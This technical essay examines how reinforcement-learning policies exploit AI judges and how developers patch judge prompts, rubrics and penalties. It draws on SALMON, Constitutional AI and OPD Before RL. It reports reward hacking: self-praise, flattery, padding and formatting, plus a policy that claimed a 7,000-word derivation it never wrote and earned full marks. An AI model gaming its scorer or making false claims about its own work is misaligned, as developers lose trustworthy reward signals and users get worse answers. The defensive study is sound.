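A veto is a negative criterion with the largest possible penalty, so a false alarm wipes out a good answer's entire score. A veto also erases the differences between answers when an exploit has already spread. If all eight answers in a group praise themselves and the judge catches every one, all eight score zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge catches each one independently with probability 0.8, it will miss at least one in 83% of such groups, and the missed answers are the only ones with a positive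 advantage. If the judge missed them because of their wording, training will reinforce that wording. A fixed deduction would at least preserve the differences in quality among the answers that the judge caught.

### Rewritten principles in Constitutional AI

Developers were already rewriting an AI judge's instructions in response to exploits in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. A language model compared two answers to a request under a written principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful one. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the assistant on the reward model's scores.

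Policies trained for too long became harsh towards users who made harmful requests and added stock phrases to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, which happens when optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to quality. They responded by rewriting some of the principles. One version has the model choose the less harmful answer while avoiding answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

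Bai and colleagues report only that the rewrite "seemed to improve behavior qualitatively", and they give no figures for it. They also thought it helped to use 16 principles instead of one and, in one version of the method, to keep the labels' confidence between 40% and 60%, because more confident labels led to more extreme answers. The results don't show how much the new wording contributed.

The set-up probably limited the rewrite's effect. Only three of the 16 published principles warn against preachy, accusatory or condescending answers, and the researchers drew one principle at random for each comparison. If all 16 were equally likely, only about 34,000 of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons included such a warning. None of the principles mentions stock phrases, and several call for friendly, polite or thoughtful answers, which may well have favoured the comforting boilerplate.

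The principles also directly affected only the labels. The reward model did not receive the principles as input, so new wording had no effect on the policy until the researchers had produced new comparisons and trained the reward model on them. The researchers were therefore revising the labeller's instructions and then retraining the reward model.

### SALMON's principles against three exploits

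Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) removed that delay in *SALMON* by training a reward model that reads principles each time it scores an answer. To make the training data, a language model compared pairs of answers under each of ten principles, such as being concise or ethical. For each pair, the researchers then sampled a few of these principles and reversed some at random. They labeled the pair according to the sampled principle on which the two answers differed most.

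For example, answer A might score 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. If the researchers reverse the ethics principle, B's two-point lead on ethics becomes a two-point lead for A. That is the largest difference, so A is labeled the preferred answer. Sun and colleagues report that the reward model learned from the reversed principles to follow prohibitions as well as requests.

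In preliminary runs, the policy exploited this reward model in three ways. It gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, praised itself at the end of its answers, and taught more than the user had requested, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues wrote one principle against each. The principle against self-praise was along the lines of "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". The reward model received these principles along with three drawn at random from a standard list of 14, and needed no further training.

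Sun and colleagues call these interventions "markedly effective". Their numerical evidence comes from testing the reward model on fixed answers. They took pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and measured how often each scorer picked the answer people had preferred. They then repeated the test after adding a short passage of self-praise that begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction." They apparently added it to the worse answer in each pair, since scorers that did well on ordinary pairs fell far below 50%.

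| Scorer | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with added self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that reads no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Language model prompted to choose the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| SALMON reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON reward model, safety principles | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON reward model, principles against exploits | 69.8% | 89.8% |

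The new principles had a very large effect, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by only 2.3 points compared with the helpfulness principles. The scorers in the second and third rows followed instructions to favour helpful answers, and both usually chose the worse answer when it claimed to be helpful. The reward model that reads no principles did much better.

The 89.8% is also higher than the same scorer's 69.8% on ordinary pairs. A scorer that ignored the self-praise would have stayed near 70%, so this one counted it heavily against an answer. That penalty corrected about two-thirds of the pairs the scorer had otherwise ranked wrongly, because the answer with the self-praise was always the worse one. If good answers contained the self-praise, the same penalty would presumably make many of them lose to worse ones. That may be acceptable during training, since the aim is to make self-praise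 disappear, but it shows that "avoid X" in a scorer's instructions can work as a strong penalty.

The test doesn't fully support "markedly effective" for other reasons too. It uses a single passage that fits the principle closely, so it doesn't show whether the scorer would catch subtler self-praise, and it doesn't cover the other two exploits. Most importantly, Sun and colleagues don't compare a policy trained with the three principles against one trained without them, so the test provides evidence about the scorer but only suggests an effect on the policy. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 during reinforcement learning, but that gain reflects the whole procedure, not only the three principles.

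The training reward also included a length term that favored longer answers on general questions and penalized them on reasoning questions. The penalty discouraged unnecessary worked examples on mathematics problems, so even a drop in that exploit could not be attributed to the principle alone.

The over-teaching may have come from the principles themselves. Two of the standard principles are that answers should serve "to educate while keeping the user engaged" and that they should give extensive detail. A policy that adds a second worked example is arguably following both. Sun and colleagues kept these principles and added a prohibition, so the reward model had to balance conflicting instructions. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* instead recommends, in its prompt for revising criteria, sharpening the boundaries of existing criteria first and adding a new one only if a recurring problem still doesn't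 fit any of them. By that rule, the first repair would have been to limit "educate" to what the user asked about.

### Prohibitions in recent training rubrics

Moonshot AI's rubrics for Kimi K2 include prohibitions, such as the rules against self-justification and opening with compliments. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes these as "prescriptive rubrics" meant to eliminate reward hacking. The judge compares pairs of answers using these rules, a set of core values, and human-written criteria for particular kinds of request.

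This arrangement has no fixed penalty. Moonshot can mark a rule as mandatory, but the judge may still weigh it against what the report calls "internal priors", so a violation might decide one comparison but not another. That flexibility helps when a rule doesn't suit the request, as with the cover letter. But if the judge favors confident, self-congratulatory answers, it can also override the patch.

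Other rubrics give each prohibition an explicit weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write a separate rubric for each question and sort the items into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. Pitfall is the natural category for a patch, but the prompt defines its items as common mistakes or omissions and instructs the model to highlight "things often missed". An item about something often missed will likely be another check that the answer mentions a fact, which adds to the weight on including facts instead of balancing it. The prompt places conciseness under Optional, so padding an answer will probably lower its score less than leaving out a fact.

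A more basic difficulty is that the rubric writer is given the question and a reference answer but none of the policy's answers. It can include an item for a predictable error, such as confusing two drugs, but it has no evidence that this particular policy has started ending every answer with a testimonial.

*Eat Your Precision* instead writes prohibitions from an actual answer. A separate rubric has already given credit to the units of the answer that make a required point. The model then looks for faults in the remaining units and may write a criterion only for a fault it finds there. Each criterion has a scope, which describes a kind of content, and a prohibition, which a grader can check by reading the unit alone unless the fault is repetition. If a credited unit has the same property because of the point it makes, the model must narrow the scope or drop the criterion. This checks for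 false alarms, because a rule that penalizes good material in one answer would probably do so in others.

The rule that an instruction's scope may not be a position in the answer deserves wider use. For example, a ban on opening praise covers only the first sentence, so a compliment in the last sentence would still be allowed. The examples below apply the same principles to the four recurring biases.

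| Bias | Vague criterion | Criterion a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "The answer is too long." | "The answer repeats a point it has already made." |
| Flattery | "The answer is sycophantic." | "The answer compliments the user or the question when the user did not ask for an opinion of either." |
| Self-assessment | "The answer tries to influence the grader." | "The answer contains a sentence that praises its own accuracy, completeness or helpfulness." |
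| Format | "The answer is over-formatted." | "The answer has a heading with only one sentence or bullet point under it." |

The third column avoids questions of motive and degree, which a judge is likely to answer inconsistently. It also mostly avoids combining several requirements in one item, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges repeatedly gave credit for such items when an answer met only some of the requirements. The flattery criterion still has two parts, because without the exception it would penalise feedback the user had asked for. The checkable wording covers less, though. For example, an answer can be bloated without repeating itself, so length may need several narrow criteria or a token limit in code.

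A person should probably read the criteria before training starts, whoever wrote them, because a prohibition that is too permissive lets the exploit through. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely, compared human-revised rubrics with rubrics from three language models on 200 training tasks. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that people mainly correct criteria that are too permissive or too vague.

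### How large the penalty has to be

A patch can be well worded and still too weak. Suppose an exploit raises an answer's score by $b$. The patch deducts $\lambda$ whenever the judge flags the behaviour. The judge flags answers that contain it with probability $\rho$, and it wrongly flags clean answers with probability $\varphi$. On average, an answer with the exploit then gains $b$ and loses $\lambda\rho$, while an equally good clean answer loses $\lambda\varphi$. The exploit's average advantage over the clean answer is

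$$b-\lambda\rho+\lambda\varphi = b-\lambda(\rho-\varphi),$$

so the exploit stops paying when

$$\lambda(\rho-\varphi) > b.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the bonus is 0.3, the penalty is 0.5, the detection rate is 0.8 and the false alarm rate is 0.1. The left side is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35, slightly more than 0.3, so the exploit no longer gives a net gain. If the policy then replaces "This response is accurate" with "These are the figures a specialist would give you", and the judge flags the new wording only 40% of the time, the left side falls to 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15 and the exploit gives a net gain again.

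In the first section's group of four answers, the worst answer, D, praised itself. Using the same numbers, with detection at 0.8, D's expected score is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. The others each lose 0.05 to false alarms and average 0.483, so training discourages D. With the reworded version, D averages 0.5 against a group mean of 0.4875, so training still slightly reinforces it.

Average detection can hide this problem. If the judge catches 90% of blunt self-praise and 40% of the subtle kind, and 80% of the policy's self-praise is blunt, average detection is 80% and the patch seems to work. But subtle self-praise still gains points while blunt self-praise now loses them, so training will push the policy towards the subtle kind. The condition has to hold separately for each wording the policy is likely to produce.

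In this example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.0 for the penalty to work against the reworded version, but a larger penalty also makes each false alarm more harmful. False alarms that hit clean answers at random add noise with a standard deviation of $\lambda\sqrt{\varphi(1-\varphi)}$, which is 0.15 at a penalty of 0.5 and 0.3 at a penalty of 1.0. The best of the four answers was only 0.1 above the average, so the noise would hide much of the difference in quality within any single group, though the difference would show up over many groups.

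False alarms are worse when they aren't random, because they create a new bias. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 40% of clean answers that include a safety warning and 5% of those that don't. With a penalty of 0.5, including a warning lowers a clean answer's score by 0.175 on average, and the policy will learn to leave warnings out. If the judge flags clean answers as often as exploiting ones, no penalty will help. Better detection therefore usually helps more than a larger penalty, and one way to try to improve it is to require the judge to quote the offending passage.

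For a negative criterion, a developer has to convert the weight into a penalty on the final score. In the reward formula from the first section, the denominator is the total weight of all criteria, so an item with weight −3 deducts 3/11 of the scale if the other items add up to 8, but only 3/43 if they add up to 40. The bonus changes too when it comes from undeserved credit on the other criteria, because those criteria now make up a smaller share of the total. If $W$ is the total weight of the other criteria, $b$ is the bonus before the patch and $w$ is the size of the new negative weight, the condition becomes

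$$w(\rho-\varphi) > bW.$$

With the first set of numbers, $w$ has to exceed about 3.4 when $W = 8$, so a weight of −3 leaves the exploit open and a weight of −4 closes it. When $W = 40$, $w$ has to exceed about 17. A developer who adds "self-praise, −4" to every rubric will fix the short rubrics and leave the long ones open. It is safer to scale the weight to the rest of the rubric, or to subtract a fixed amount after the formula produces the score. Capping the rubric's total reward would also limit the problem. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, has such a cap.

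A veto has a different break-even point, because its cost depends on how much the answer had to lose. If $q$ is the score that an answer deserves, a clean answer keeps $q$ with probability $1-\varphi$, and an exploiting one keeps $q+b$ with probability $1-\rho$. The exploit stops paying when

$$q(\rho-\varphi) > b(1-\rho).$$

| Patch (bonus 0.3, false alarms 0.1) | Detection 0.8 | Detection 0.4 |
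|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.5 | Closed | Open |
| Veto | Closed for answers that deserve more than about 0.09 | Closed only for answers that deserve more than 0.60 |

A veto thus deters exploits strongly when the answer is otherwise good, but weakly when it is poor and would score low anyway. This is a weakness because all the exploits that Lyu and colleagues observed appeared on hard problems. A fixed penalty that can push the score below zero avoids it, but many scoring formulas, including the one above, never go below zero.

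## Testing the fix on fixed answers, bias by bias

Before any training, a developer can estimate the detection and false alarm rates in the break-even condition by having the judge score the same set of answers under the old prompt and the new one. Any change in score then comes from the edit or from randomness in the judge.

### Building the test set

The basic unit is a pair: an answer, and a copy that differs only in the suspect feature. For the egg question, one pair is "About ten minutes." and "About ten minutes. This response is accurate and complete." If training scores each rollout on its own, the test should too. The average difference estimates the bonus that the judge pays for the feature:

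$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(y_i^{+}) - J(y_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the plain answer, $y_i^{+}$ is the same answer with the feature added, and $J$ is the judge's score. A patch should bring $\hat b$ to zero, or below zero if the policy has already learned the exploit.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of $\hat b$ is 0.04 with 25 pairs and 0.02 with 100. A test with 25 pairs therefore can't distinguish a bonus of 0.05 from no bonus.

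These pairs show only whether the patch catches the exploit. The test also needs a second set of answers in which the same feature is legitimate, because a crude patch will mark those down too.

| Bias | Pair in which the feature should earn nothing | Pair in which the feature should not lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A plain answer, and a copy that repeats its points | A full answer to a broad question, and a copy cut to less than half |
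| Flattery | A plain answer, and a copy that opens by complimenting the question | A user asks whether a study plan is sound. One answer truthfully says that it is, and the copy leaves this out |
| Self-assessment | A plain answer, and a copy that calls itself accurate | A user asks how certain the answer is. One answer says so, and the copy doesn't |
| Format | An answer in prose, and the same words under headings and bullets | A user asks for a table comparing three phones. One answer has the table, and the copy has prose |

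The test also needs ordinary answers without the feature, preferably from the current policy. These show whether the new prompt lowers scores for one kind of answer, such as those with safety warnings, more than for the rest.

An edit that doesn't change a prompt's meaning can still shift a judge's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the score descriptions in a prompt, or replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, and measured how well each judge's ranking of answers matched GPT-4.1's. On one set of 320 chat answers, the rank correlation for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the descriptions appeared in random order. GPT-4o was much steadier, but on another set its correlation rose from 0.757 to 0.779 when the descriptions ran from best to worst. A developer testing a patch could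 easily mistake a rise that small for a sign that the patch worked. It is therefore worth also testing an edit that keeps the prompt's meaning, and trusting the patch only if its effect is clearly larger.

The pairs also need checking. When Soumik (2026) used a language model to write longer versions of 50 answers, 16 came out shorter than the originals. In the original version of *Judging the Judges* (not the study by Liu and colleagues with the same main title), Soumik confused an answer's position with its length, which inflated the measured preference for long answers. The corrected version compares the answers' actual lengths. Self-praise, compliments and headings can be inserted directly with code, which avoids relying on a model's rewrite. Padding is harder, because a model that writes filler may accidentally add useful content.

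### Length

Paired tests for length date back to the early work on AI judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased copy before the original, so a list of five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. Those judges are obsolete, but the design is still good because the longer answer is no more complete than the original.

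Soumik tested newer judges, though all date from 2025 or earlier. Each judge compared two answers and chose A, B or a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other, averaging 178 words against 64. The extra text was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The length preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and an unbiased judge would score about zero.

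Soumik compared a basic prompt with eight other strategies. Two of these change only the instructions in a single call. One gives the judge a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), and the other requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third, the combined strategy, merges these two into one prompt and runs it twice with the answers in opposite order, recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. The remaining strategies mostly add calls, other judges or a reference answer.

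| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The judges differ so much under the basic prompt that no single length instruction can suit them all. An instruction to favour concise answers might help with Llama but strengthen Claude's preference for short answers. The step-by-step prompt moved four judges towards the longer answer and left the fifth where it was, and the combined strategy reduced the length preference only in Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 50 pairs and no ties, a score near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so any single shift could be chance, though the overall direction is less likely to be. Soumik concludes that no strategy systematically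 reduces length bias across the judges and calls this an open problem.

However, none of the strategies told the judge to ignore length or penalise padding. They are general advice on judging well, and criteria such as completeness and reasoning depth may even favour longer answers. The results therefore show that a better general prompt doesn't remove length bias, but they provide little evidence on whether a targeted patch like the ones in the previous section would.

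On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human graders from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also moved Claude's length preference from −0.12 to +0.14. A developer who looked only at agreement, the usual measure of a judge, would have adopted the new prompt and started to reward padding.

Most of the gains in agreement were small as well. Soumik compared a strategy with the basic prompt 20 times, and five of the differences were significant before correction. With that many tests, one is likely to look significant by chance, so Soumik applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. Three gains remained significant under one statistical test and two under another. The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, never significantly. The step-by-step prompt produced a significant gain only for Claude (7.3 points), and that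 gain remained significant after correction under just one of the two tests.

Running the judge twice with the answers swapped, a method Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, because a disagreement between the two verdicts counts as a tie, and a tie is always wrong on these items. Swapping also has no use for a judge that scores answers one at a time, as most of the judges in this report do during training. Instructions had mixed effects on LLMBar. The step-by-step prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the rubric lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 58.5%.

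Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about that kind of judge in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They took 50 questions, each with a good answer, and wrote 11 altered versions of every answer, including a needlessly verbose one. Six judges scored them from 1 to 10 under a detailed rubric that stressed correctness and relevance. Most judges scored verbose answers slightly below clean ones. GPT-4o, for example, gave verbose answers 8.78 on average and clean ones 9.12.

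The test set makes this apparent lack of length bias hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o had scored it 9 or higher. Yet in the main test, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.94 to answers with irrelevant or false citations, which had passed the same filter. A 0.34-point difference for verbosity means little when the same judge's scores can differ by five points between the filter and the test.

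Gao and colleagues also compared the detailed rubric with a minimal prompt that asked only for a score from 1 to 10. For this test, they fine-tuned small models on 50 clean or 50 altered answers and had GPT-4o score what those models wrote, not the verbose answers themselves. The detailed rubric lowered every average score by 0.21 to 0.98 points. They conclude that detailed prompts make judges harsher but leave the relative penalty on biased answers about the same, so the sensitivity comes from the judge rather than the prompt.

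| Questions | Lead of the clean-trained model, minimal prompt | Lead of the clean-trained model, detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Open-ended | 0.40 | 1.17 |

The rubric widened the lead on two sets of questions and narrowed it on the third, so these figures are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. The lead matters more for training than how harsh the scores are overall. But the two models may also differ in real quality, so a wider lead could reflect better judging rather than less bias.

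Changing the prompt had little effect on JudgeLM, whose average scores moved by at most 0.22 in either direction. Gao and colleagues suggest that it had learned its criteria during training. If so, new instructions may do very little for a developer with a specially trained judge, and a paired test would show this within an hour or so.

### Format

Format was the largest bias Soumik measured. When shown the same content in plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. The preference was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result.

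Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs, without knowing which order to expect. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for the four judges. The sample was only two people, who agreed on just over half the pairs, but even with a generous margin of error, the human figure would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

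The step-by-step prompt reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. These are the clearest reductions from any instruction in the study, but most of the bias remains, so a policy would still gain from adding headings. The combined strategy also had the judge reason step by step, but it barely changed the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and raised Claude's to 0.73, so the benefit may depend on what else the prompt contains.

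Soumik recommends either removing formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it, but tested neither. Gao and colleagues propose telling the judge to ignore "stylistic flair", also without testing it. The evidence on direct instructions against format bias is thin, so a developer should run a paired test on their own judge before relying on one.

Removing the formatting with code is more predictable, because the judge can't reward headings or bullets it never sees. But a judge that receives plain text can't check a table the user requested, and a policy that already over-formats isn't penalized for it. The method also leaves structure in the wording untouched, such as the rigid three-part layout in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

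The test questions strongly affect the result. Claude preferred the formatted version in every pair on mathematics and factual questions, but showed no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45) and formatted text for factual questions (+0.40), which nearly cancelled out in its average. A developer who trains on medical questions should build the test pairs from medical questions, because a general set could make a biased judge look neutral.

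### Self-assessment

Instructions work best against self-assessment. Sun and colleagues had already gotten a scorer to penalize an inserted passage of self-praise by adding principles to its input. *OPD Before RL* adds a test on answers that a policy had actually learned to write.

The policy first learned from answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained by reinforcement learning on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, one answer to a physics question claimed to contain a full derivation of at least 7,000 words and to meet the rubric criteria. It contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks.

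Keyword matching flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) as making such claims. The same judge regraded the flagged answers under the patched prompt, which barred credit for bare claims and required supporting quotations. A separate check then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

| Scoring stage | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
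|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.830 |
| New prompt | 0.422 |
| New prompt and check of the quotations | 0.404 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the whole drop came from the flagged ones, which lost an average of about 0.54 under the new prompt and another 0.02 from the check. The judge could evidently recognise an empty claim once the prompt told it to look for one. The new prompt added both the ban on crediting claims and the demand for quotations, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The demand for quotations may well have mattered more than the check's small effect suggests, because a judge that has to look for a supporting passage may find that none exists.

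A similar patch worked on a related exploit. In a second run with a different prompt for the teacher model, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced bullet points such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. A simple rule that looked for five or more such bullets flagged 42.6% of the answers. When the judge regraded these and had to find evidence that the content was there, the mean score of all answers fell from 0.677 to 0.362, which implies that flagged answers lost about 0.74 on average.

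Three points limit what a developer should expect from the same patch. The policy had optimised its answers against the old prompt, so the test doesn't show how well the new prompt would hold up against a policy trained on it. No reference judge or person checked whether the new scores were right. And only flagged answers were rescored, so the test didn't measure how often the new prompt wrongly penalised clean answers.

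The results for the researchers' preferred training method, which began with a different way of learning from the teacher, don't fill that last gap. Regrading lowered that policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889, but keyword matching had flagged just 1.7% of its answers, so the regraded answers lost roughly 0.3 each on average. Some of these may have been empty claims and others good answers that happened to contain a suspicious phrase, and the averages don't show how many were of each kind.

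### Flattery

Of the four biases, flattery has the least evidence. Soumik's pairs don't include it. Gao and colleagues include answers with a positive, agreeable or empathic tone, but they report scores for these only under the detailed rubric, so there is no comparison with a weaker prompt or with an instruction against flattery. Instructions against self-assessment worked, which suggests that an instruction to discount compliments might work too, since both are easy to spot in the text. This is a guess, and a compliment may influence a judge differently from a claim of accuracy.

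A developer can run the missing test with little effort. Code can place one of 20 compliments before each of 100 plain answers, and the judge can score both versions under the old and new prompts. It would help to write the patch using only ten of the compliments and keep the other ten for the final test, because a judge might learn to spot "What a thoughtful question!" and miss "You've clearly done your homework."

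Such pairs cover only compliments, but a flattering answer can also agree with a user's mistaken belief. Testing for this takes questions that contain an error, each with one answer that corrects the user and another that agrees with the error. The answers differ in truth as well as tone, so the test measures whether the judge puts accuracy before agreement, and a patch against compliments shouldn't be expected to change the result.

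### When the patch marks down good answers

Overcorrection, in which the judge penalises a feature even where it belongs, is most likely with length, because many answers need to be long. A patch that reads "prefer shorter answers" will correctly lower the scores of the padded copies in the first column of the test set, but it will also lower the scores of the complete answers in the second.

Soumik's data contain the closest thing to a test. In 25 further pairs, the judge compared a complete answer averaging 485 words with a copy cut off at about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of pairs under each of the three prompts in the length table. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall, from 25 correct choices out of 25 to 22 under the combined strategy. That was also the only case in which a strategy reduced a judge's preference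 for padding.

The two changes may have the same cause. The combined strategy records a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, and on MT-Bench it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of ties from 3% to 16%. Extra ties pull a length preference towards zero and reduce the number of correct choices, even if the judge is no better at telling padding from content. If the bonus for padding shrinks, a developer should check that complete answers still lead by as much as before.

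The scores Gao and colleagues report may show mild overcorrection. Most judges gave slightly lower marks to verbose answers and to answers that showed their reasoning step by step. For a technician who has to verify a diagnosis, that reasoning could be the most useful part of the answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a rubric that emphasises correctness and relevance, under which such steps look less clear.

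For its final evaluation, *OPD Before RL* uses a prompt meant to prevent this kind of damage, with GPT-4o-mini regrading every answer rather than only the flagged ones. The prompt lists behaviours that should lose credit, such as unsupported claims of completeness and padding by repetition. It also lists things the judge must not penalise, including headings, summaries, verbose organisation, completed derivations, and outlines whose promised content appears later. It adds that a self-praising sentence "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere".

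The prompt also has the judge give two verdicts on every criterion, one as an ordinary grader would and one after excluding shortcuts. A criterion can lose credit only if the judge confirms a clear shortcut in the answer with high confidence and lists that criterion as affected. This design is worth copying because it leaves a record of every point the patch removed, so a person can read a sample and count the mistakes. But giving both verdicts in one call may influence each of them, and the first may differ from the verdict the judge would have given under the old prompt.

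The exceptions also have a drawback. "Verbose organisation" is close to the padding that a length patch should catch, and a policy might learn to present its filler as a summary. How strictly to write the exceptions depends on which error is worse, and the two kinds of pairs in the test set measure each one.

### When the prompt fits only the sample

A developer who keeps revising a prompt and checking it on the same few answers will eventually find wording that suits those particular answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a language model scored code quality from 1 to 5, and an automatic process rewrote its prompt to bring the scores closer to reference scores. With the resulting prompt, the judge matched the reference score 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

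The gap on new material was probably wider than those figures show. The full set appears to include the 15 tuning cases, since Wahi describes it as 15 directories scored by senior engineers and 39 scored by a model. In that case the judge matched 12 of the 15 engineer-scored directories and 16 of the 39 model-scored ones (41%). Part of the fall could come from the change of scorer rather than from overfitting, because the model's reference scores only approximated what the engineers would have given.

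A sample of 15 is too small to support a figure like 80%, since the 95% interval around 12 successes in 15 runs from about 55% to 93%. Choosing the best of several prompts makes the figure even less reliable. If ten prompts each had a true agreement of 50% and their results on 15 cases were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one scored 67% or more, and the developer would naturally keep the top scorer.

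Repeated rewording also did little for Wahi's judge on the full set. The judge initially matched 25 of the 54 reference scores. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the score definitions to make the judge less lenient, added rules that capped the score for particular defects, and had the judge verify its reasoning step by step. In those rounds, it matched between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. Matches rose to 28, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 of a point.

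Wahi takes this as evidence that constraints on the form of the output work better than advice about content. This is plausible, because a judge that has already written a score may produce reasons to defend it. But the gain was five directories over the previous round and three over the starting prompt, which is weak support for a general rule. Total agreement may also have hidden partial successes. A rule about memory leaks could have worked perfectly on the few directories that had them without visibly changing the total, so testing a patch for a specific fault requires pairs that contain that fault.

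In *OPD Before RL*, an instruction halved the mean score of a set of answers, while Wahi's instructions had almost no effect. The two studies differ in judge, task and measure, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the difference is that an unsupported claim of completeness is visible in the text, whereas Wahi's judge had to decide how serious a fault was. In one case, code silently discarded every error, and the judge praised it as defensive. The judge's review had already picked out the code, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped.

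Held-out answers are the standard protection. In Wahi's process for improving other prompts, a program splits the cases once, before any revision. The models that propose revisions see only the tuning cases. After each round, the program reports a single score for the held-out cases, not which ones failed. It warns when the tuning score rises and the held-out score doesn't.

Held-out testing only works with enough cases. On Wahi's largest set, an optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain was only two cases, though Wahi considers it good evidence that the improvement was general. The smaller sets had four to eight held-out cases, each worth 12 to 25 points, and Wahi acknowledges that so few cases detect only gross failures. Paired answers are easier to produce than expert scores because the developer knows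 in advance which answer should not gain, so a held-out set of 100 pairs is a realistic target.

The test code can also produce a false success. In an early version of Wahi's system, the process that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the program silently recorded a 3 for each one. Because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. In a paired test, the same fault would give both answers the same score, so the bonus would be exactly zero and the fix would appear to have worked. The test should therefore count unreadable replies separately and confirm that the patched judge still scores good answers higher than bad ones.

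## Retraining the judge

Some scorers can't be fixed with a better prompt, either because they don't take one, like most reward models, or because they barely respond to it, as Gao and colleagues found with JudgeLM. In those cases the developer has to retrain the scorer on examples of the exploit labelled with the right verdict.

### Building the pairs

The training examples can come from the policy, since an audit has already found answers that the judge scored too highly. The developer pairs each of these with a better answer to the same question and labels the better one as the winner.

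Some labels will be wrong, because an answer that has the suspect feature is occasionally the better one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such errors while building training pairs for *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. In one case the user had written "I want to argue with you", and a language model produced a neatly formatted reply that was supposed to lose. That reply was a useful guide to arguing well, and it was better than the one labelled as the winner. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck every pair, which removed 11.9% of them. A reward model they trained without this check did worse on most benchmarks.

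### Choosing the loss

A reward model usually learns from the pairwise preference loss:

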